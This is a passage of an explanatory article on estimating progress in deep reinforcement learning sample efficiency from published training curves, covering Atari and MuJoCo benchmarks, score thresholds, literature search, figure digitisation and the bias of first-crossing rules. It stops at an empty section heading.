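# Measuring sample-efficiency progress in deep reinforcement learning from published training curves

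## Samples, training curves and what sample efficiency means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated or real robot. It receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned. Such agents have mastered Go and dozens of video games, but they need a lot of practice. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, pointed out that people can learn an Atari game in minutes, while some of the best algorithms of the time needed tens or hundreds of millions of time steps, equivalent to several weeks of continuous play.

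An algorithm is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given score. Researchers routinely publish training curves, which plot an agent's score against the experience it has used, so sample efficiency can be tracked over time without rerunning experiments. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used these curves to find how much experience each algorithm had needed to reach a fixed score, and estimated that the amount needed was halving every 4 to 24 months, depending on the task.

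### How an agent learns

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. This exchange counts as one sample, or environment step. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to a stopping point, such as one game of Pong, and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards over the episode. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state of the environment.

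DQN (short for deep Q-network), the agent with which DeepMind set the standard for Atari in 2015, derives its policy from a value network. This network takes in recent screen images, which stand for the situation *s*, and outputs for each joystick action *a* an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, so that it keeps finding out about moves it would otherwise neglect. To improve the estimates, the training program takes a recorded step, in which action *a* in situation *s* brought reward *r* and led to situation *s′*, and compares Q(*s*, *a*) with

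*r* + γ · max Q(*s′*, *a′*),

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available next. This target combines the reward that really arrived with the network's own estimate of the best that can follow. The program then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap. (For stability, an older copy of the network supplies the second term.)

In robot tasks, actions are amounts of torque rather than button presses, so the agent can't list every action and pick the best. Algorithms for these tasks usually train a second network, the policy network, to output actions that get high values from the value network.

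DQN stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so a single step can contribute to many updates. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when DQN's developers switched replay off. This is off-policy learning, in which the data come from older versions of the policy or from a different agent. An on-policy algorithm, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), learns only from steps just collected with the current policy, and then has to collect more. As this difference would suggest, off-policy algorithms account for almost all of the improvements Dorner found.

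The replay ratio is the number of network updates per environment step. DQN's is 0.25, or one update every four steps. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) builds on BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a 2023 Atari agent that performs best at a replay ratio of 8, which is 32 times DQN's. An algorithm can therefore use fewer samples by doing more computation, and sample counts alone don't measure that extra computation. Kaiser and colleagues' SimPLe agent is a more extreme case. It learns to predict the game's next screen image, then practises in a simulated game made from its predictions. It took 102,400 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one, and only the real steps count as samples.

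### Three test beds

The Arcade Learning Environment, the oldest of the benchmarks in Dorner's study, gives agents access to games for the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees the screen and chooses among up to 18 joystick inputs. DeepMind reported results on seven games in 2013 and 49 in 2015, and a follow-up to DQN added eight more to make the suite now known as Atari 57. Agents are usually allowed 200 million frames per game. Kaiser and colleagues cut this to 100,000 agent steps on 26 games, a benchmark now called Atari 100k that was still in use in late 2026. They kept games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, did better than chance within the 100,000 steps. Atari 100k therefore favours games that an agent can start to learn quickly, and its results don't generalize to the full suite.

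OpenAI Gym, a software toolkit from 2016, includes a set of simulated robots that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. A typical one is HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner. In the current version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the agent sets the torque on six joints twenty times per simulated second. It observes 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body parts. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small effort penalty (0.1 times the sum of the squared torques), and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The penalty can't exceed 0.6 per step, so an agent that scores 2,000 averages between 2 and 2.6 metres per second. Scores on the other robots follow different scales and have no natural maximum, so averaging scores across tasks makes little sense.

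Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, set out to fix this. Their tasks use the same physics engine and similar bodies, but nearly all of them limit the reward at each step to between 0 and 1, so scores over an episode of 1,000 steps run from 0 to 1,000. Their cheetah earns a tenth of its speed at each step, up to a ceiling of 10 metres per second, so an average of 4 metres per second scores 400 points here and between 3,400 and 4,000 in Gym. A score of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but according to *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the same software, anything below 800 is clearly sub-optimal. Agents can learn these tasks from the body's state, as in Gym, or from camera images. For a pole balanced on a cart, the input is either five numbers or a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free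 Reinforcement Learning from Images*). The image version is harder, because the agent must first work out from the pixels where the body is and how it is moving. Dorner used the image version, and researchers are still working on it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, test their agent on it with the last three images as input and a budget of one million environment steps.

Atari has the same problem of incomparable scales as Gym, and researchers deal with it by measuring every game against two reference points, random play and a human tester:

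human-normalized score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score).

In Pong, for example, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. Feigenbaum and colleagues list −20.4 for random play, 15.0 for a human and 13.4 for BBF after 100,000 steps. BBF's human-normalized score is therefore (13.4 + 20.4) / (15.0 + 20.4) = 33.8 / 35.4, or about 95%. The same agent scores roughly 1,170% on Breakout and almost exactly zero on Private Eye. A few games like Breakout can dominate the mean, which is why Dorner used the median over the 57 games. However, an agent can improve a great deal on the hardest games without changing the median. A score of 100% also doesn't imply mastery, because the human score comes from a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game. Papers don't all use the same human scores, either.

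### Frames, steps and hours

An Atari console draws 60 frames per second. With the usual frame skip of 4, the agent chooses one action per step and the software repeats it for four frames. For the same amount of play, a paper that counts frames will therefore report a number four times as large as one that counts steps.

| Amount of play, per game | Agent steps | Frames | Time at 60 frames per second |
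|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k budget | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours |
| Usual Atari 57 budget | 50 million | 200 million | 38.6 days |
| Largest run in Dorner's record | 22.5 billion | 90 billion | 47.6 years |

(Dorner's paper prints the middle figure as 38.6 hours, which is a slip: 200 million divided by 60 is 3.33 million seconds, or 926 hours.)

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommend counting all frames, including skipped ones, because how often an agent acts is one of the algorithm's design choices. They also warn against counting episodes, which was the measure used in the first Atari benchmarks. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that learns early gets more practice per episode than one that learns late.

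Action repeat also makes step counts ambiguous in continuous control. Kim and colleagues apply each action for two environment steps and make one update per decision, so they count 10,000 updates as 20,000 environment steps. Their million environment steps are therefore half a million decisions, which is the number to compare with papers that count decisions.

### Holding the score fixed

Dorner defines an algorithm's sample efficiency on a given task, at a given score threshold, as 1/S, where S is the number of samples the algorithm uses before it reaches the threshold. If one algorithm's training curve reaches 400 points after two million steps and another's after one million, the second algorithm is twice as sample-efficient at 400 points. S counts only the samples used in the plotted training run and excludes those the researchers used beforehand to try out settings.

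The alternative is to fix the number of samples and compare scores, as Atari 100k does. Fixed budgets are convenient. Every algorithm has some score after 100,000 steps, whereas an algorithm that never reaches the threshold has no S at all. The trouble comes in interpreting the difference. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised an average human-normalized score at 100,000 steps (one that leaves out the top and bottom quarter of results) from 0.84 to 0.96 by combining five copies of BBF. That is an improvement, but is it equivalent to saving a tenth of the samples, or half? The two scores can't settle it, because the answer depends on how steeply the curves are rising at that point. Dorner's argument for fixing the score is along these lines. An extra hundred points may be trivial in one game and very hard in another, and it isn't clear that twice the score is twice as good in any meaningful sense.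 Half the samples for the same score means half the practice, whatever the game. (The score itself can still mislead. Machado and colleagues note that agents in some games pile up points by looping through small rewards while ignoring what a human would take to be the object of the game.)

Kaiser and colleagues presented the same experiment comparing SimPLe with Rainbow in two ways. One fixed the score and counted the steps Rainbow needed to match what SimPLe had achieved in 100,000. Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. The other fixed the number of steps and divided SimPLe's margin over random play by Rainbow's, a ratio that means something different in each game. Both relied on a weak baseline. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for short runs, each agent did better on half of the 26 games.

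Comparing algorithms by the samples they need to reach a fixed score makes the result depend on which score is chosen. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, Ufrecht et al., 2025) illustrates this with two training curves that cross. One algorithm improves quickly and levels off, while the other starts slowly and ends higher. The first reaches a low threshold sooner but may never reach a high one. So for algorithms without a proof that they reach the optimum, which includes practically all of deep reinforcement learning, sample efficiency is defined only for a given threshold.

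Their own definition is also stricter about variation between runs. Two runs of one algorithm can differ a lot, so they train each algorithm 100 times and count the time steps at which fewer than a chosen share δ of the runs are at or above the threshold. They say that one algorithm outperforms another only if it needs significantly fewer samples at some combination of threshold and δ, and significantly more at none. Published curves rarely allow this comparison. SimPLe's results, like those of Feigenbaum and colleagues, rest on five runs per game, and all one can read off an averaged curve is roughly when the average reached the threshold.

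### Why count samples at all

The number of samples an agent needs hardly matters for a video game. A single simulator can produce more than 6,000 Atari frames per second, a hundred times faster than real play, and researchers can run hundreds of simulators in parallel. Dorner cites a 2019 system by Espeholt and colleagues that generated a billion frames of a simulated environment other than Atari for 25 dollars. When experience is this cheap, the obvious way to get a higher score is to use more of it, and the largest Atari projects increased the amount they used per game 450-fold between 2015 and 2020.

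A physical robot can't be sped up like a simulator, and it breaks. A million steps of HalfCheetah amount to about 14 hours of running, which is easy to simulate but difficult for a real machine that keeps falling over early in training. Progress that depends on ever more simulated practice therefore does little for anyone who has to train on real hardware, while reducing the number of samples needed would help directly. Dorner acknowledges that another solution is to build simulators accurate enough that what an agent learns in them transfers to the real machine, which S wouldn't capture. But simulating the real world well is often prohibitively hard, and in those cases the number of samples determines whether training is practical.

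Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, had a different reason for wanting the number reported. Researchers can push up final performance with arbitrary amounts of computation, so a ranking by final score may compare budgets rather than algorithms. They suggested also counting how long an agent takes to pass a threshold, for instance 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. (They proposed counting in episodes, which runs into the objection above.)

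The idea of separating better methods from bigger inputs is older than deep reinforcement learning. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) estimated that around half of the improvement in fields such as computer chess and Go came from faster hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown fixed the score at the accuracy of a well-known 2012 image classifier and measured how much computation later networks needed to match it. Dorner's study uses the same design but counts samples instead of computation.

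## Choosing the tasks, the score thresholds and the papers

### Tasks

Each point in the trend comes from a published training curve, so a task is usable only if many researchers have worked on it. Dorner therefore chose tasks by popularity. Dorner found three benchmarks for real robots, but they had too few published results for a trend. Of the 31 papers that cited one of them, only one contained a result on it, and the other two benchmarks had fewer than ten citations each. By contrast, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) counted 2,295 citations for the Arcade Learning Environment by March 2022 in *Atari-5*, and 1,275 in total for four rival suites of game-like tasks.

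The curves also have to be comparable, so most papers must run and score their agents by the same rules. On Atari, Dorner relied on the no-op protocol, in which a test episode begins with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, so that an agent can't do well by repeating one memorized sequence. Three algorithms dropped out of the main comparison because their papers left it unclear whether they followed this rule. (Gym's robot tasks exist in several versions, and many papers don't state which one they used.)

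Finally, a task needs a wide range between failure and perfect play, so that weak early algorithms can pass some threshold while strong later ones still have room to improve. Aitchison and colleagues tested how well an algorithm's score on a single Atari game predicts its median over the whole suite. Zaxxon alone accounted for 90% of the variation in the median (on a logarithmic scale), and Surround for 0.2%. Surround, Pong and Tennis probably predict the median poorly because most algorithms easily reach their low maximum scores. Games that require a lot of exploration before any reward also predict it poorly, because many algorithms score no better than chance. A low maximum does less harm when comparing the samples needed to reach a fixed score, since two agents that both end up perfect at Pong may have needed very different numbers of samples. Games on which most agents never improve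 on random play remain unusable.

Dorner acknowledges that popular tasks are probably the ones where progress has been fast and sustained. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a critique of how machine learning researchers choose their tests, describes a mechanism that would produce this bias. Early interest in a benchmark attracts more interest, while benchmarks that are awkward to use fall out of use. Once a family of algorithms catches on, researchers also put more work into tuning it, which improves its results further. Tasks on which nobody made progress leave few published curves, so they don't get measured. The measured doubling times are therefore likely to be shorter than they would be for a task picked at random, and the published curves can't be used to correct for this.

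Even a popular benchmark can draw most of its results from a few groups. Aitchison and colleagues found 17 algorithms with full Atari 57 results on the website Papers with Code, and only one came from a group outside Google and DeepMind. Running all 57 games is expensive, so the trend in full Atari 57 results largely describes the work of one company.

Treating a task as a stand-in for similar ones is also risky. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared algorithms on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that exists in both Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, running each algorithm 30 times. SAC (soft actor-critic), which doesn't learn a model of its environment, solved the Gym version and struggled with the other. Two algorithms that do learn such a model, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the Control Suite. The Control Suite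 robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after a fall, when the robot earns nothing. The longer episodes don't explain most of the gap, because only MBPO suffered much when the researchers made Gym episodes continue after a fall too. It is therefore safer to report doubling times task by task than to pool them into one figure for the field.

### Thresholds

On Atari, Dorner's thresholds were the median human-normalized scores of four early algorithms, DQN and three of its successors. The successors were Double DQN, which uses a second network to stop DQN from overestimating values; Dueling DQN, which estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds; and C51, which predicts a probability distribution over total rewards instead of a single average. In continuous control, Dorner used round numbers: 2,000 and 6,000 points on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, 1,000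 and 3,000 on three other Gym robots, and 400, 600 and 800 on the Control Suite tasks.

A threshold taken from an algorithm is easy to interpret, since S is then the number of samples a later algorithm needs to catch up with, say, DQN. In *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking numerical optimization algorithms, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) extend the idea to a series of thresholds. For each of several budgets, they choose the easiest target that the reference algorithm takes longer than the budget to reach. With DQN as the reference and budgets of 25, 50 and 100 million frames, this would give three Atari scores of increasing difficulty. The designer then only has to decide on budgets, which are easier to judge than scores, although the thresholds depend on the choice of reference algorithm.

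The end of the algorithm's training curve is a better source for the reference score than the results table. The table usually gives the performance of the best trained agent, and Dorner noticed that Atari training curves rarely get that high. DQN had the second-largest shortfall, so if the threshold were its score from the table, DQN itself might have no S.

When a score threshold is low, an efficient algorithm can cross it so close to the left edge of the plot that nobody can read off where it crossed. Dorner had to leave out three algorithms at the 2,000-point threshold on HalfCheetah for this reason. Other plots didn't show the relevant range of scores. Dorner looked at 22 combinations of task and threshold in continuous control and flagged five where an excluded result might have set a record. Four were at the lowest threshold for the task and one was at the middle threshold. Leaving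 out algorithms that cross too early to read hides progress, because they are the most efficient ones.

High thresholds leave few data points because many algorithms never reach them. For those algorithms, as Hansen and colleagues note, the published run gives only a lower bound on S. The series also starts later. On Atari, with C51's score as the threshold, the best-so-far series changed only once in three years, which leaves very little data for fitting a line.

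Using several thresholds also helps because training curves can cross. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, retrained old algorithms on Atari 100k. Dueling DQN reached a median human-normalized score of 23%. C51 and the later QR-DQN and IQN, which all predict distributions, reached 9%, 8% and 5%. Algorithms of this type are stronger in runs of 200 million frames, and Korkmaz's explanation is that a richer prediction takes more data to learn. Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified setting with linear models, that a smaller, less accurate model can do better while data are scarce and a larger one can overtake it later. Progress at low and high thresholds may therefore come from different inventions, and the estimated rates can differ a lot. For Hopper, Dorner's doubling time was 24 months at 1,000 points and 8 months at 3,000.

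Three thresholds per task seem a reasonable minimum. The lowest should be within reach of the earliest algorithms, and the highest near the best scores of the first few years. All three should be fixed before anyone reads off the values of S. Otherwise it would be easy to pick, even unintentionally, the threshold with the most impressive trend.

### The search

Dorner started with papers already familiar to Dorner, then searched Google Scholar. For each benchmark, the search covered papers citing the one that introduced the environment, the one that introduced the specific benchmark, or the first major use of deep reinforcement learning on it. Dorner checked the 30 most relevant results from all years, then the top 30 since 2019 and the top 30 since 2020. Finally, if a paper on the list quoted results from another paper in a comparable setting, Dorner added that paper too, and repeated this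 until no new papers turned up.

The two searches of recent years were meant to catch new record-setting papers that hadn't yet had time to collect citations, but they also skew the sample. An unremarkable paper from 2020 only had to rank in the top 30 for its year, while one from 2016 had to rank high among papers from all years. Following comparisons between papers won't find many of the older papers the search missed, since authors mostly compare their work with strong predecessors. As Dorner points out, the search was therefore more likely to find recent papers that set no record than old ones. This hardly affects the records themselves, but it can affect the trend line, because in Dorner's main fit every paper adds a point at the record standing on its publication date. Extra papers from 2019 and 2020 give those years more weight, which makes the estimated trend slower if the record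 did not improve during that time. Taking the top 30 results for each publication year separately would remove most of this imbalance.

Finding papers by following comparisons also fails when a whole line of papers omits the same baseline. According to Korkmaz, papers on Atari 100k kept comparing their algorithms with Rainbow and its variants because Rainbow had done very well in long runs, and they left out Dueling DQN. Even the DrQ paper left it out, although DrQ is built on Dueling DQN. Dorner's search still found Dueling DQN, but a search that started from Atari 100k papers might not.

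Many of the papers the search finds are unusable. Dorner collected final Atari scores for 22 agents but found sufficiently detailed curves of the median score for only 13 algorithms. MuZero, one of the strongest agents in 2019, wasn't among them. The Dueling DQN paper contains no training curves, so Dorner took that algorithm's curve and six others from the later Rainbow paper.

A method that needs more samples than the record and scores no higher may never be published, but its absence matters little for a best-so-far series. Luck matters more. If ten groups try equally good methods, the group with the luckiest training runs may set a record and publish it, while some of the others drop the idea. The published record will then look better than the methods are, and Dorner warns that a single noisy outlier can hold a record for a long time.

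### Admitting and dating results

A training curve is usable only if its horizontal axis can be converted into environment steps. Dorner rejected two papers that plotted scores against "iterations" and one that used "learner steps", because none of them made clear how much experience each unit represented. Dorner also excluded ACER, an Atari algorithm, because its paper didn't clearly explain what a step was, and ESAC, an algorithm for robot tasks, because the distance from 0 to 0.5 on its axis differed from the distance from 0.5 to 1.

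If the possible error is small or has a known direction, it makes more sense to keep the result and note the problem. Dorner converted episodes into steps by multiplying by the standard episode length of 1,000 steps. This may overstate S where an episode can end early, as when Gym's Hopper falls over, but it won't understate it. Later versions of the paper on SLAC, an algorithm that learns from camera images, mention 10,000 steps of preliminary training that the curves in earlier versions may have left out. When Dorner added these steps, no doubling time changed by more than 0.3 months.

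Each result gets the date of the first version of the paper that contains it, usually a preprint. A later version that reports a clear improvement gets its own entry. Dorner did this for SLAC and for TD3, a 2018 algorithm for continuous control, because the first versions of both papers already had strong results and the second versions improved on them. A curve taken from someone else's paper still gets the date of the original work, so DQN's curve from the Rainbow paper is dated 2015, not 2017.

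Retuned baselines need a different rule. DDPG is a 2015 algorithm for continuous control. The November 2016 paper that introduced Q-Prop, a rival algorithm, included a better-tuned version of DDPG, which was the first reported to reach 6,000 points on version 1 of HalfCheetah. Dorner entered this version separately and gave it Q-Prop's date. That is right for a record of published results, since nobody had shown this performance in 2015, but it means the record counts better settings for an old algorithm as progress.

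### Papers that weren't trying to save samples

Most early Atari researchers wanted high final scores and had little reason to economize on samples. In *EfficientZero*, an Alignment Forum post about a new Atari agent of that name, gwern (2021) explains that DQN becomes roughly ten times as sample-efficient if one trains it much more often on its stored experience. This takes more computing time, which Atari researchers usually try to save. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) had already used extra training on stored experience to set a record for data efficiency on Atari. Their agent, data-efficient Rainbow, was largely a 2017 algorithm with new settings. At the 11-month doubling time that Dorner found for DQN's score, a tenfold gain would correspond to three years of progress.

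In the comments on gwern's post, Dorner shared a plot of the best results by year that included both Rainbow and data-efficient Rainbow. Another commenter said it made little sense to put them in one time series, and suggested filtering out agents that weren't meant to be sample-efficient. If the data-efficient version had come out first, and someone had only later run Rainbow for as long as possible to get the highest score, the same two algorithms would have shown no progress in sample efficiency. Dorner agreed that this was a problem for trends over time, and thought a separate analysis of Atari 100k would be useful. There had been too little history for one when Dorner wrote the paper, because interest in sample efficiency had only picked up in late 2019.

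The objection is a good one, and a best-so-far series only partly answers it. A later paper that uses samples freely can't make the record worse, but an early one sets the starting point, and if its authors could easily have used a tenth of the samples, the trend that follows is too steep. Dorner argues that neglect of sample efficiency would do no harm if it were equally common in all years, but concedes that it probably wasn't. Dorner also argues that if the effect were large, the early results should lie well above the trend line, and they don't. This is weak evidence that the effect is small, because if researchers' interest in saving samples grew gradually, the points could still lie close to a straight but steeper line.

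Excluding papers that weren't aimed at sample efficiency would remove nearly all Atari results before 2019. A better approach is to keep every paper, label it by whether sample efficiency was an aim, and fit the trend once to all the papers and once to only those with that aim. A much slower trend in the second fit would suggest that part of the overall gain came from a change in research aims over time. Whoever labels the papers should use the abstract and the main comparison, and assign each label before reading off S.

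### Checklist and template

A result goes into the dataset if:

- the task, its version and the type of input match the rest of the series;
- the paper follows the usual evaluation protocol, or the entry notes the difference;
- the horizontal axis converts into environment steps, or at least gives a bound;
- the plot shows where the curve crosses the threshold, or allows a bound on S;
- the first version containing the result has a known date.

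Results that fail go on a separate list with the reason, so others can check whether any might have set a record. Each combination of algorithm, task and threshold gets its own row. The example below is the retuned DDPG.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task, version and input | HalfCheetah, Gym version 1, body state |
| Score threshold | 6,000 |
| Algorithm | DDPG, retuned |
| Source of the curve | Q-Prop paper |
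| Date and reason | November 2016, first publication of the retuned result |
| Unit on the axis | Episodes, converted at 1,000 steps each |
| S | Steps at the first crossing of 6,000, or a bound |
| Aim of the paper | Low sample use (the title promises "sample-efficient" learning) |
| Doubts | Part of the gain over the original DDPG comes from tuning |

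## Reading the number of samples off a published curve

Once a paper passes the checklist, the researcher has to turn its training curve into a value of S. If the raw data behind the curve are public, this takes a few lines of code. Otherwise, the researcher has to measure the figure, find where the curve crosses the score threshold, convert that position into environment steps, and note how far off the result could be.

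### Released run logs

Many training programs log the score and the number of steps taken so far. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly 25,000 of these logs publicly available. They include runs on Atari games and Gym's simulated robots, and they record the number of interactions at each score, so readers don't have to estimate it from a plot. Some software libraries also have their own archives. According to Huang and colleagues, Dopamine's developers consistently release raw evaluation scores for several runs, but Spinning Up's developers publish the curves without the data.

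Looking for a training log is worth some time. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent recover the same values from scientific figures and from the tables behind them. The agent got 90.0% right from the figures and 97.4% right from the tables, and using the tables cost about a quarter as much.

Many of the logs in Open RL Benchmark come from library maintainers who reran an algorithm, and small differences in code or settings can change the results a lot. Each rerun therefore needs its own row in the dataset. If a rerun reaches the threshold in far fewer samples than the original paper's curve, it should count as a retuned baseline and be dated to the rerun.

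### Measuring the figure

Digitising software converts positions in an image into values. In WebPlotDigitizer, a popular program, the user clicks on two tick marks on each axis, enters their values, and then clicks on points along the curve. If the ticks for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are at pixels *p*₁ and *p*₂, a click at pixel *p* stands for

*x* = *x*₁ + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) · (*p* − *p*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

On a logarithmic axis, the same formula gives log *x*. The two ticks should be as far apart as possible, so that a slight misplacement of either has little effect on the readings between them.

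*Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* (Turner, Korevaar and colleagues, 2023) tested this procedure on 43 time-series graphs for which the underlying data were also available. Four people each digitised every graph. They read the vertical axis very accurately but misread the horizontal one by at least half a time period on 9% to 35% of the graphs, depending on the person. A common cause was probably tick marks that didn't line up with data points. In two cases the axis skipped a value, which threw off the calibration.

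These errors barely affected Turner and colleagues' results, because their statistical model used only the order of the points. They matter more for sample efficiency, since S is read off the horizontal axis. On a typical graph in the study, with 40 points, half a period is a little over 1% of the axis. An error of that size is tolerable for a late crossing but serious for an early one. Turner and colleagues suggest using more than one reader for graphs that show lines without marked points, as most training curves do. One of their readers typically took three minutes per graph, so a second reading takes little time.

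The sample count should come from the line showing the mean or median over runs, and the dataset should record which of the two it is. The edge of the shaded band is not a substitute, because the band's meaning varies between papers. Huang and colleagues found that it can show one standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range of runs or a 95% confidence interval, and some papers don't explain it.

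On a linear axis, a one-pixel error matters more the earlier the crossing is. If the axis is 600 pixels wide and covers 200 million frames, one pixel is a third of a million frames. That is an error of 0.3% if the curve crosses at 100 million, but a third of the value if it crosses at 1 million. So if authors keep plotting the whole run, S gets harder to read as algorithms get better. Logarithmic axes avoid this problem. With 600 pixels for the range from 100,000 to 200 million frames, one pixel is about 1.3% of the value everywhere. Many PDFs store figures as line coordinates instead of pixels, and the researcher can enlarge these figures without losing detail.

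A vertical error also shifts the point where the curve crosses the threshold, by the error divided by the curve's slope. If the score is rising by one point every 1,000 steps, placing the threshold five points too high adds 5,000 steps to S. When the curve has nearly levelled off and rises by one point every 20,000 steps, the same error adds 100,000 steps.

AI models can do some of this work, but they still need supervision. Zhang and colleagues asked sixteen models to read single values from figures in biology preprints. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. Two common errors are a problem when reading S. Models misjudged positions between the ticks of logarithmic axes, and they often gave the value of a nearby tick instead of the plotted value. One bar had a value of 4.99 and visibly extended past the last labelled tick,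 at 4, but eight of the sixteen models answered 4.

Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, found that models extracting a whole chart invented regular grids of points and put points in empty regions. Accuracy seemed to depend largely on how much a model had already written, which is a reason to ask only for the stretch of curve around the threshold. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, got more accurate tables by taking the median of several readings of the same chart. Even so, in *PlotPick*, which presents an open-source tool for running such models on batches of figures, Carstensen (2026) tells users to check every value against its figure. Drawing the extracted points on top of the original plot makes this quick.

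Researchers can first test a human or automated reader on figures whose underlying data are known. In *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function*, a study of human muscle, the researchers digitised 80 values from their own papers with an average error of 0.85%. For training curves, Open RL Benchmark can supply the test cases.

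### Why the first crossing comes too early

Dorner recorded the number of samples at which a curve first reaches the threshold. Researchers who compare methods for training neural networks use a similar rule. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes it as the simplest approach, and the benchmark's latest results, in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), are still based on the time each method takes to reach a target.

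Measured scores fluctuate, so a single lucky evaluation can reach the threshold well before the agent's typical score does. The recorded crossing is too late only if every evaluation between the true crossing and the recorded one falls short. The first-crossing rule is therefore biased towards early crossings, as Dorner acknowledges.

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose an agent's true score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 200 million frames. Its developers evaluate it every million frames, and each evaluation has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true score reaches the threshold of 0.8 at 160 million frames. At 150 million it is 0.75, so an evaluation reaches the threshold if it is at least one standard deviation too high, which happens about 16% of the time. Many evaluations before 160 million could cross the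 threshold early, so the median first crossing is at about 149 million.

That understates S by 7%, which wouldn't matter much if it were the same for every algorithm. But it depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the median first crossing moves to about 131 million, so an algorithm with erratic results looks more sample-efficient than a steady one with the same true curve. It also depends on how often the developers evaluate. With the original noise and four evaluations per million frames, the median is about 143 million, simply because there are more chances to be lucky. (Averages over many runs or games are usually less noisy than single runs, so the bias in a published average is often smaller.)

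Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017), in *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms*, showed a related problem in an experiment with simple search programs. Each program had 500 noisy measurements in which to find the best solution to a small puzzle. At its best settings, one program visited the best solution in 85.6% of trials. When it had to return that solution as its final answer, its best success rate was 39.0%, because noise often led it to move on. The definition of success also affected which settings looked best. A second program did best by measuring each candidate once when a visit was enough, but seven times when the final answer counted.

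Something similar applies to a training run that reaches the threshold and then drops below it. In principle, the developers could save the agent at that point and use it. But one noisy score doesn't show that the saved agent is good enough, and testing it takes more samples.

There are three obvious remedies, and the table shows what they would do in the example.

| Rule for finding S | Median result (true value: 160 million) |
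|---|---|
| First evaluation at or above the threshold | 149 million |
| Start of the first two such evaluations in a row | 158 million |
| Start of the first three in a row | 162 million |
| First crossing after averaging each score with the five before and five after | 158 to 159 million |
| Crossing of a fitted curve that never falls | 160 million |

Requiring the agent to hold the score is easy to explain and rules out isolated lucky results, but the right length for the hold depends on the noise and spacing of the evaluations. In the example, requiring two evaluations in a row is slightly too lenient and requiring three is slightly too strict. Longer holds would increase S further.

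Smoothing removes most of the bias if the average is centred on each point. If the average only uses past scores, as a running average often does, the curve lags, by five million frames when the average covers eleven evaluations. Many published curves are already smoothed, and Huang and colleagues found that most authors who smooth their curves don't give enough detail to reproduce the smoothing. Without those details, a researcher can't tell whether the crossing is early or late, and should note this instead of smoothing the curve again.

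The third remedy is to fit a curve that never falls, on the assumption that true performance only improves during training. Wherever a score is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no value is lower than its predecessor. A shortcut for finding the crossing is to subtract the threshold from each score and keep a running total of the differences from the start of training. The total falls while most scores are below the threshold and rises once most are above it, and the fitted curve crosses the threshold where the total is lowest. In the example, the estimated crossing is within about six million frames of the true one nine times out of ten.

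Fitting a curve seems the best default, provided the plot shows enough of the training curve on both sides of the threshold. It fails if the agent really does get worse, for example because training becomes unstable, since the fit then averages the good period with the collapse. A hold rule is better in that case. Either way, it makes sense to record the first crossing as well, so that the new values are comparable with Dorner's.

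These rules locate the crossing only to within the distance between evaluations. If an agent scores 390 points at 400,000 steps and 430 at 500,000, a straight line between them reaches 400 points at 425,000. Dorner interpolates some values this way. The estimate is reasonable, but the plot only supports a range of 400,000 to 500,000 steps, which belongs in the dataset next to the estimate. If reading errors or a different crossing rule could plausibly put S outside the range, the range should be wider.

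### Converting the axis into steps

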